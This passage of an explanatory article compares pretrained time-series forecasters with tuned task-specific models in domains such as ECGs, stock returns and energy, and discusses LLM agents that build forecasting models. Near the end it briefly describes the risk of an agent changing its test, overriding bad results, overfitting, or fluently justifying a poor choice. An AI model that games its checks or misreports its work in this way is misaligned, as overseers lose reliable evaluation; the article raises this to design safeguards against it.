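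Li, Peng and colleagues also tested general forecasters, including TimesFM-3 and Chronos-Bolt, by freezing them and training a linear classifier on their outputs. Aether's ranking error was on average 3.6% lower than that of the best outside model on each task, a small lead for a specialist. They also tested frozen, randomly initialised versions of Aether, which resemble ROCKET, a method that trains a linear classifier on random features. Pretraining improved the 720-million-parameter network's average score by 6.4% over the randomly initialised version. ROCKET's random features are much more carefully tuned, so the lead over ROCKET itself might be smaller.

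### Hearts and brains

Li, Bonassi and colleagues trained more than 120 networks on 2.3 million ECGs, some with labels and some without. Networks trained with labels learned to detect six heart conditions, but hardly improved beyond about a million parameters. Those trained without labels kept improving with size and data. On datasets from elsewhere, their scaling exponent for data was 4 to 16 times larger, depending on the architecture, so each extra batch of recordings helped them more. Because this ratio compares exponents, it doesn't mean that training without labels needs a sixteenth of the recordings.

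A likely reason is that a network can answer six yes-or-no questions and ignore everything else in the recording, whereas ImageNet's 1,000 categories forced networks to learn many different features. Going from 9 to 927 kinds of label improved results on the same hospital's data, but the gains elsewhere varied a lot with which labels the researchers picked.

*Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (Al-Masud and Strodthoff, 2026) compared five ways to pretrain on up to 11 million unlabelled ECGs. The best was contrastive predictive coding, in which a network learns to tell the true continuation of a recording from several decoys. It gave the lowest error on detecting structural heart disease at every number of labelled examples. Because this method is a form of forecasting, forecasting may be one of the better ways to reduce the number of labels other tasks need.

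They credit architecture more than scale. Their networks had only 3 million parameters and used a state-space design, which updates a running memory along the series. This design consistently beat transformers and convolutional networks, and wider or deeper versions did worse. Li, Bonassi and colleagues found something closer to Sutton's pattern. Convolutional networks performed best at most sizes, but at the largest sizes, transformers pretrained without labels overtook them on conditions that were not in the training labels. The results are compatible, since an architecture's built-in assumptions could easily matter most for small networks.

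The evidence that scale helps is weaker for brain recordings. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through the scalp, and the signals are noisy and differ a lot between people. *CSBrain* (2025) reports steady gains from 10 to 9,000 hours of unlabelled EEG, but *CodeBrain* (2025) reports diminishing returns between 1,000 and 9,000 hours. Pretrained models also don't consistently beat specialist networks. In one test in *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), a specialist called CNN-T scored 64.8 and four pretrained models scored between 36.0 and 61.8, but in another test all four beat it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites a comparison of twelve models in which small specialist networks trained from scratch sometimes won.

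Nine thousand hours is tiny next to Google's 2 billion, so EEG may be at an earlier stage. Additional hours may also help less than expected if they come from the same few people or the same device. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) warns that most demonstrations of scaling for wearables used uniform hardware worn in the same place, and that differences between devices could get worse with scale.

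### How much of the gap labels explain

A shortage of labels explains almost none of the gap between forecasting and vision. Developers already have trillions of values with the right answers attached, yet simple baselines still tie with large models on some tasks. Forecasters instead need a record of causes and more years of history.

The shortage of labelled data explains much of why larger models have not brought consistent gains in classification. Nobody could have trained the networks that won ImageNet on 217 examples, and ROCKET's long success is due in large part to the small size of the archives. But the shortage can't be the whole explanation, because ECGs have had more labels than the ImageNet contest for some time, and neither larger models nor larger datasets have consistently improved results there. Narrow labels and differences between hospitals probably matter too.

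Computer vision has moved away from human labels since 2020. Meta trained DINOv2, released in 2023, on 142 million unlabelled images, and a linear classifier on its frozen features then labelled about 86% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. Google's watch models use a reconstruction method that also came from vision. Missing labels should therefore be a temporary obstacle for sensor data too, provided that companies and hospitals can pool enough recordings, as Google could because it sells the watches.

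Captions will be harder to replace. CLIP's images came with text because people describe the pictures they put online, and hardly anyone does this for a vibration trace. The nearest equivalent is a cardiologist's report on an ECG. Al-Masud and Strodthoff found that MERL, which learns from ECGs and text together, did worse than their much smaller networks, which had no text. They attribute this to MERL's convolutional design, so it is still unclear how much the reports help.

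## Task-specific models and the agents that now build them

A company can also skip pretrained forecasters and fit a model only to its own data. Many papers compare pretrained models with weak versions of these task-specific models, so the most useful tests are those where researchers took some care with both.

### Linear models

DLinear, which Ailing Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past values. It beat the more complex transformers of the time on the standard long-horizon datasets. Those transformers were trained on one dataset at a time, so the comparison didn't test pretraining.

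DLinear splits the history into a moving average and a remainder, and learns separate weights for each. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, showed that several popular designs of this kind are ordinary linear regression in disguise. Call the history x, the moving average Mx, and the two sets of weights A and B. The forecast is then

A·Mx + B·(x − Mx) = [AM + B(I − M)]·x

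The square bracket is a single table of weights, so the split doesn't enlarge the set of possible forecasts. It doesn't shrink the set either, because setting A and B to the same table makes the bracket equal to that table. Linear regression with a squared-error loss has an exact solution that a program can calculate directly, without thousands of small training steps. The exact solutions gave better forecasts than step-by-step training in 72% of Toner and Darlow's test settings.

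In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested pretrained models against an even older method, autoregression, which predicts the next value from a weighted sum of the latest ones. Most automatic ARIMA packages consider only about five past values by default, so with hourly data they can use the value from the same hour yesterday only through separate seasonal terms. Xu and colleagues wrote a program, Auto-AR, that usually allows up to 512 past values.

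Auto-AR runs a statistical test to decide whether to forecast the values themselves or the changes between them. It then uses the Bayesian information criterion to choose how many past values to include. The criterion adds a fixed penalty for each extra weight. With 10,000 hours of data, an extra weight must raise the log-likelihood by at least ln(10,000) / 2, or about 4.6, to be included. Finally, Auto-AR fits the weights on a graphics chip.

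The test covered seven datasets at four horizons each. The errors below are averages of the root mean squared error:

| Model | Parameters | Training on the target data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTM, larger version | 5 million | fine-tuned | 0.538 |
| MOMENT | 385 million | fine-tuned | 0.550 |
| Auto-AR | 513 | from scratch | 0.551 |
| DLinear | 700,000 | from scratch | 0.567 |
| TimesFM, first version | 200 million | none | 0.574 |
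| Auto-ARIMA | 10 | from scratch | 0.896 |

Auto-AR's error is 39% lower than Auto-ARIMA's, the usual classical baseline. An untuned autoregression with a long history already scores 0.556, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the longer history. A researcher who compared a new network only with Auto-ARIMA would have concluded that classical methods were poor on these datasets.

Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that tuned autoregression (Auto-AR) matches or beats every open-source pretrained forecaster. This is slightly overstated, since TTM's error is 2.4% lower. TimesFM, without any training on the target data, was only 4% behind Auto-AR. Several of the pretrained models were language models adapted to forecasting, an approach the leading developers have since mostly abandoned. The result is still striking for a formula with 513 weights, and it held up fairly well when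 Xu and colleagues cut the training data to 20%, where only one pretrained model beat Auto-AR.

Xu and colleagues also built a program that designs a convolutional network for each task. Its networks beat every pretrained model in genomics but could not compete with the best pretrained forecasters on time series, so the researchers turned to autoregression. Their decision to try this old method with a longer input history helped more on time series than the automated search did.

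Xu and colleagues concluded that forecasting had not yet had its "BERT moment". BERT was a 2018 language model that outperformed its predecessors by so much that most researchers stopped training language systems from scratch. Ameet Talwalkar, one of Xu's co-authors, also co-wrote the Toto 2.0 report. By June 2026, Khwaja and colleagues had suggested that the first Toto and its contemporaries were that moment, and wrote that pretrained forecasters had begun to match or exceed tuned statistical baselines.

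No single task-specific network is clearly the best. Brigato et al. (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, trained about 5,000 networks to compare eight models on 14 datasets. Slight changes to the experimental setup or the error measure were enough to overturn claims of progress. A fair test of a pretrained model therefore needs to compare it with several tuned task-specific models.

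### How much data a task-specific model needs

A pretrained model should have its largest advantage when a company has little data of its own. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* measures how much training data it takes to end that advantage. The study covers 30 datasets and trains four classical methods (seasonal naive, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and the boosted-tree program XGBoost) on the latest 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data. The break-even point is the smallest training size at which one of these methods matches the best of six zero-shot models.

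| Result | Datasets | Break-even point | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model ahead at every size | 16 | none | road traffic, pedestrian counts, electricity use |
| Classical method ahead with 5% of the data or less | 6 | 21 to 6,324 values | exchange rates, river flow, wind farms |
| Classical method needs 20% or more | 8 | 24 to 22,177 values | hospital figures, tourism, sunspots |

The six early wins for classical methods came mostly on smooth series that change little from one step to the next. This early group had the least noise, although the researchers had expected noisy series to favour classical methods because pretraining can't help with noise. Road traffic, one of the noisier series, favoured pretrained models at every size. A likely reason for the early wins is that the latest value of a smooth series, or a simple continuation of it, is already so good a forecast that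 a large network can improve on it only slightly.

The break-even sizes are much less precise than they look, because for 10 of the 14 datasets with a break-even point, the reported size is only an upper bound. The smallest training set for the wind-farm series was 2% of 316,224 values, or 6,324, and a classical method already won at that size. ARIMA, the best classical method on that series, uses only the latest 200 training values however many it receives, so it might well have won with a few hundred.

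The classical methods also ran with handicaps. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA could represent cycles of at most 24 steps, so they missed the daily cycle in 15-minute readings, which is 96 steps long. XGBoost was not tuned, and because it forecast raw levels, it could not follow a trend beyond its training range. The study averaged each large collection into one series, which ruled out the approach that won M5, training trees on thousands of products at once. Better baselines would probably move some break-even points earlier. Newer pretrained models would tend to move them later, since the six in the study were versions of Chronos-Bolt, the first Moirai and Lag-Llama.

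Results on the shortest series could easily be luck. The test period is the last fifth of each series, about 17 months of the 84-month hospital series, which is long enough for only one 12-month forecast. Exponential smoothing had the lower error there, with a MASE of 0.83 against 1.22, but a different year might have reversed the order.

For short series, with fewer than about 700 training values and some seasonality, the researchers recommend starting with a zero-shot model and checking it against classical methods as records grow. On the ten datasets that met these conditions, classical methods lost on four and had too little data to fit on the other six while less than 20% of the history was available. With the full history, they won on four. Apart from this rule, simple properties of a series didn't help predict which methods would win, so a company has to run a trial on its own data.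 A classifier given each series' length, seasonality, noise and autocorrelation picked the right group 40% of the time, while always guessing that the pretrained model would win was right 53% of the time.

Two studies of short or unusual series gave clearer support for pretraining. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting*, forecast monthly prices of corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton from only 200 to 400 past values per crop. The five pretrained models took the first five places among 17 methods. Repeating the last price came sixth, ahead of every neural network trained from scratch, even though those networks had been extensively tuned.

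Wang and Zhang then compared the models' forecasts of yearly average prices with those of the US Department of Agriculture, which uses futures prices. Time-MoE's error was 54.9% lower than the department's on wheat and 18.5% lower on corn, and TimesFM's was 6.9% lower on soybeans. The department's forecasts were more accurate on cotton. The monthly ranking is better evidence because these yearly comparisons use the best model for each crop, which nobody could have picked in advance, and the recent test period contains at most eight yearly prices per crop. On wheat, 14 of the 17 methods also beat the department, so its forecasts for that crop were probably poor.

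Yu, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting*, tested pretrained models on a kind of data that was probably absent from their training. Companies log the steps of their procedures, and each series counts how often one step directly follows another in each period, such as a payment following an approval. These series are sparse and irregular. On four such logs, pretrained models generally had lower errors than statistical models and models trained from scratch. Earlier studies had found that machine learning improved only modestly on statistical baselines for this kind of data.

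### Stock returns

Finance is a hard test for pretrained forecasters because most predictable patterns disappear once traders find and exploit them. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) compares pretrained models with linear models, neural networks and tree methods such as CatBoost, using 34 years of daily share returns from 94 countries and regions.

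For investors, the size of a forecast error matters less than the ranking of shares. Suppose a model forecasts returns of 3% and 1% for two shares, and the actual returns are 0.2% and −0.1%. Both forecasts are far off, but a trader who buys the first share and bets against the second earns 0.3%. Rahimikia and colleagues therefore also simulated a portfolio that buys the shares with the best forecasts and bets against those with the worst, rebalancing every day. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return by its volatility. These are the results for US shares when each model received 512 past days:

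| Model | Yearly return before trading costs | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 47.0% | 6.39 |
| Chronos trained from scratch on returns | 36.8% | 5.42 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | 20.2% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned on returns | near zero | 0.07 at best |

With only five past days of data, the zero-shot model's squared error was 47% higher than the simple benchmark forecast's, while CatBoost's was 0.25% higher. Even CatBoost got the direction of a share's return right only about 51% of the time. A daily portfolio of thousands of shares can turn that small edge into a large return on paper.

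The Chronos model trained only on returns was the small configuration, while the zero-shot and fine-tuned versions used the large one. General pretraining therefore hurt performance here, since a smaller network did better without it. But the architecture learned a good deal from the right data, and more data helped. A TimesFM network with 20 million parameters improved when Rahimikia and colleagues added returns from other countries and company characteristics to its training data. Its Sharpe ratio at 512 days rose by 4.00, reaching 7.62, which was higher than CatBoost's. Adding synthetic series instead brought similar gains.

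The results fit Sutton's essay better than the headline comparison suggests, because CatBoost is also a general learning method and won without an economist's theory of prices. Scale helped the neural networks when the added data was financial or suitably varied, although the gains depended on the model and the length of the history. The TimesFM result is one of the best among many configurations, and Rahimikia and colleagues conclude that pretrained models don't consistently beat strong benchmarks.

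At a trading cost of 0.4% per trade, all the portfolios in the cost tables had negative risk-adjusted returns, and at 0.2% only some were still profitable. The Sharpe ratios above measure how well a model ranks shares, and investors should not expect to achieve them.

### Energy

Boosted trees have a long record of winning energy forecasting contests, usually with weather data, calendar features and careful cleaning. In *FETS Benchmark*, Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026) compared tree-based models with pretrained models on 54 energy datasets, including electricity load, prices, wind and solar power, and district heating. They tuned XGBoost and random forests (which average many independently built trees) for each dataset and trained them on its full history.

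| Model | Median error across datasets |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, zero-shot with covariates | 0.472 |
| TiRex-2, zero-shot with covariates | 0.474 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 0.611 |
| Random forest, tuned | 0.696 |

Chronos-2's median normalised root mean squared error is 23% lower than XGBoost's. This comparison is better evidence than most public leaderboards provide. According to Obermeier and colleagues, GIFT-Eval has no tree-based baselines, and fev-bench runs its tree models without covariates.

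An earlier study by Hornek and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on electricity prices in five European markets, where task-specific methods consistently beat all the pretrained models. The pretrained models ran without covariates, which put them at a large disadvantage because electricity prices depend heavily on wind, sunshine and demand. The newer study also tested more recent models, so covariates may not explain all of the difference in results.

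Trees can still win on individual datasets even when they lose at the median. The winners of energy contests put far more thought into one dataset than a research team can put into each of 54. Obermeier and colleagues' result is a good guide for a company that would otherwise tune a standard tree model automatically, but a weaker one for a trading firm with a team of specialists working on a single market.

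Tuning also helped in WhatIf-Bench, where Ashok and colleagues tried 34 variants of their regression and tree models, changing the input columns, the number of past values and the way they built the training table. The best variants scored 7 to 9 points higher than the plain versions. But TimesFM-3 led plain XGBoost by about 35 points on changes that went beyond anything in the history. If tuning helped as much there, it would close only about a quarter of the gap.

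### Hand-designed features that choose between networks

When Datadog released Toto 2.0, the best overall entry on GIFT-Eval was Datadog's Toto 2.0 FnF, which combined ten pretrained models. These were the five sizes of Toto 2.0 plus Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, TiRex, FlowState and PatchTST-FM. Boosted trees set each model's weight for each forecast.

The trees never see the raw series. A program first reduces each history to a short list of numbers that statisticians designed, such as its variance, its autocorrelation and the strength of its seasonality. The sampling frequency and the horizon complete the list. XGBoost turns these features into a score s for each model, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

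weight of model i = exp(s_i) / [exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_10)]

Three models with scores of 1, 0.5 and −1 get weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. If they forecast sales of 46, 50 and 60 loaves, the combined forecast is 48.5 loaves.

Datadog trained twenty such sets of trees, one for each combination of sampling frequency and horizon class in GIFT-Eval. The training target was the average of a model's MASE and its CRPS, each divided by the seasonal naive forecast's score. The method comes from FFORMA, which placed second in the M4 competition by weighting classical forecasts in the same way.

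Toto 2.0 FnF ranked first on every GIFT-Eval measure, tying with TSOrchestra on raw CRPS. The trees gave the five Toto models 39% of the weight, Chronos-2 32%, and the other four models 29%. Khwaja and colleagues read this as a sign of the Toto family's strength, but the average Toto model received about 8%, roughly a quarter of Chronos-2's weight. The Toto models also resemble one another, which limits what a second or third one can add.

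The leading system of June 2026 therefore still used hand-designed features, although its forecasts came from networks that learned from raw values. Comparing it with a plain average of the same ten forecasts would show how much the features contributed. The ensemble learned its weights from GIFT-Eval's own training data, so a company with different series would have to retrain the trees. Each forecast also requires running ten networks with more than 4 billion parameters in total.

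### Staff time, computing and speed

For modest jobs, computing time is rarely the deciding factor in choosing between a small model and a pretrained one. In the break-even study, all the pretrained runs, including fine-tuning on 30 datasets, took about four hours on one graphics card, and the classical methods took about an hour on an ordinary processor. Xu and colleagues found that choosing and fitting an autoregression was more than three times as fast as fine-tuning any pretrained model once, and more than thirty times as fast as fine-tuning a large one.

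Speed at forecast time has also become less of an obstacle. The 313-million-parameter Toto 2.0 takes about as long as Chronos-2 to forecast 1,024 steps, although it has more than twice as many parameters. Exponential smoothing is still simpler to run, but refitting it for a million series every night also takes a fair amount of computing.

People's time is much more expensive. shakoist writes that Stripe, a payments company, took nearly a year to define the right quantity to forecast for groups of new customers. Building the checks around an ARIMA model often took months more, because one absurd forecast could lead a company to buy far too many shoes. Before one critical seasonal release at Amazon, five people came in on a Saturday to review and adjust thousands of forecasts by hand.

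A pretrained model removes the work of fitting and maintaining a separate model for each series. Obermeier and colleagues point out that a specialised model often isn't worth building for a small energy installation, and that a new solar farm lacks the long record needed to train one. Someone still has to decide what to forecast. At Amazon, shakoist's team forecast units per customer as well as total units, and spent as much time choosing what to forecast as estimating the model.

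### Agents that fit small models

shakoist expects software agents to take over this work. An agent here means a language model that can use tools, for example to query a database or run code, and decide its own next steps. In this view, forecasting's future lies in general agents that search for relevant data and then fit "something closer to a structural time-series model". A structural model has a few parameters with clear meanings, such as a level, a trend and a yearly cycle.

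By shakoist's reading, the strongest pretrained models cut error on fev-bench by about 35% to 40% relative to seasonal naive. To shakoist, gains of this size suggest that the series contain little structure to learn, and that a large network is "burning millions of parameters" to approximate a model with about ten.

On this account, knowledge of the problem matters more when records are short. An economist knows that a price gap between two closely related assets should close, and can build that into the model. A flexible network that receives both prices has to learn the relationship from a few noisy examples. More covariates don't help much, because the network still has no information about which relationships are plausible.

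shakoist gives an example from the set of 1.7 million business series. With help from the language model GPT-5 Pro, shakoist quickly built a form of exponential smoothing in which each series has its own handful of settings, pulled towards the average of all series. Suppose two years of data from one small account suggest a smoothing weight of 0.9, but the typical account has 0.3. If the average counts as much as 72 months of evidence, the combined estimate is

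(24 × 0.9 + 72 × 0.3) / (24 + 72) = 0.45

After ten years of data, the same account's estimate would be 0.675, because its own record would get more weight. This model covered about 800,000 series with roughly 4 million parameters, or five per series. A simple weighted average of past values handled the small, noisy accounts.

People could always build good models of this kind individually, but they couldn't build a thousand different ones every night, so companies turned to automatic methods that worked tolerably on everything. shakoist now proposes giving each account its own agent, which would have context on the customer, choose a model, explain its choice and pass information to agents responsible for whole products or regions.

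Both sides can cite Sutton. Developers of pretrained forecasters follow his advice by training larger networks on more time series. In shakoist's proposal, the general method that scales with computation is the language model, which produces small forecasting models through search. Sutton wanted researchers to build in methods for discovering structure, and an agent that searches over data sources and formulas is one such method. If language models keep improving quickly, the agents will get better at forecasting without anyone training a larger forecaster. But the system would still contain a good deal of human knowledge, because shakoist also wants people to set common guardrails for the agents.

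The case against large forecasters is weaker than shakoist suggests. Leading models now score well above 40% on fev-bench, while a combination of statistical methods scored only about 21%. A modest gain over seasonal naive doesn't show that a series has little structure, since part of the remaining error is noise that no agent could remove either. shakoist's best examples, such as the definition of a customer, concern decisions made before any modeling. A company could make those decisions with an agent and still forecast the resulting series with a pretrained network.

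### What agents do so far

Most agentic forecasting systems work this way. *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (2026), a survey of 47 papers, concludes from recent leaderboards that agents are becoming competitive by using strong time-series models rather than replacing them. *TemporalBench* (2026) describes several examples, including TimeCopilot, which automatically chooses and combines forecasting models and writes an explanation of the result, and TimeSeriesScientist, which divides the job into stages such as inspecting the data and selecting a model.

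These systems automate work that a company's forecasters do by hand, and pretrained networks are among their tools. This is some, but not very strong, evidence against shakoist's prediction that small structural models will win, because public leaderboards leave out much of the work an agent could do. GIFT-Eval supplies fixed series and very little outside information, so an agent can't look up a customer's contract or decide to forecast sales per visitor. Testing the full proposal would require access to a company's databases, which companies seldom publish.

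Other agents design the forecasting model itself. *EvoCast* (2026) describes a system that runs baselines fitted to the task, diagnoses where they fail, and then rewrites the code of a forecasting architecture over several rounds, keeping a record of the evidence from earlier rounds. A fixed program outside the language model's control determines whether a new version replaces the old one.

In WhatIf-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 took about 270 seconds per series when it forecast each one directly. At that speed, forecasting shakoist's 1.7 million series once would take about 14 years of continuous running, or one night with about 16,000 copies working in parallel. An agent that writes a small model and revisits it every few months would use far less compute, since the model can run every night using almost none. One agent could also cover a group of similar accounts, although each account would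 then get less of the individual attention that is supposed to be the advantage of using agents.

### Overfitting and leakage

An agent can try hundreds of models in the time a person needs for one, which makes it easier to pick a model that did well only by chance. Suppose all the candidates are equally good, but luck in a short backtest shifts each one's measured error by a typical 5% in either direction. If these shifts are independent, the best of ten candidates will look about 8% better than it is, the best of 100 about 13%, and the best of 1,000 about 16%. Real candidates tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still grows with the number of models tried.

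Ashok and colleagues chose the best of their 34 regression variants using the test data, so they refused to count them as valid baselines. An agent needs a similar rule, such as EvoCast's fixed promotion program, which stops the language model from changing the test or overriding a bad result. A fixed rule can still reward luck if it uses the same validation data in every round, so a company should keep a final stretch of data that the agent never uses, though that is hard to spare with only 24 monthly figures.

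shakoist accepts much of this, and names search, verification and failure modes as the hard problems. An agent that picks an unsuitable model will usually explain its choice fluently. The defence is that a person can read a ten-parameter model and argue with it, which is true, but nobody will read a million of them.

Leakage is harder to prevent with agents than with pretrained forecasters. An agent that searches the web during a backtest can find the answer, for instance in an annual report published after the forecast date. Removing web access doesn't fully solve the problem, because the language model was trained on text about the period being forecast. If asked to model airline passengers from data up to December 2019, it might allow for a sudden collapse in travel, which hardly any forecaster did at the time. The forecasting model would be fitted without any data from 2020, and its code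 would not reveal the leak.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), another survey, concludes that agents with open web access need live tests that resist such contamination. TS-Arena is a live testing platform for pretrained forecasters that focuses initially on energy and requires developers to register their forecasts before the outcomes exist. According to Obermeier and colleagues, it doesn't yet include systematic comparisons with methods such as XGBoost or support covariates, so it can't yet test an agent's main advantage, the ability to find outside information.
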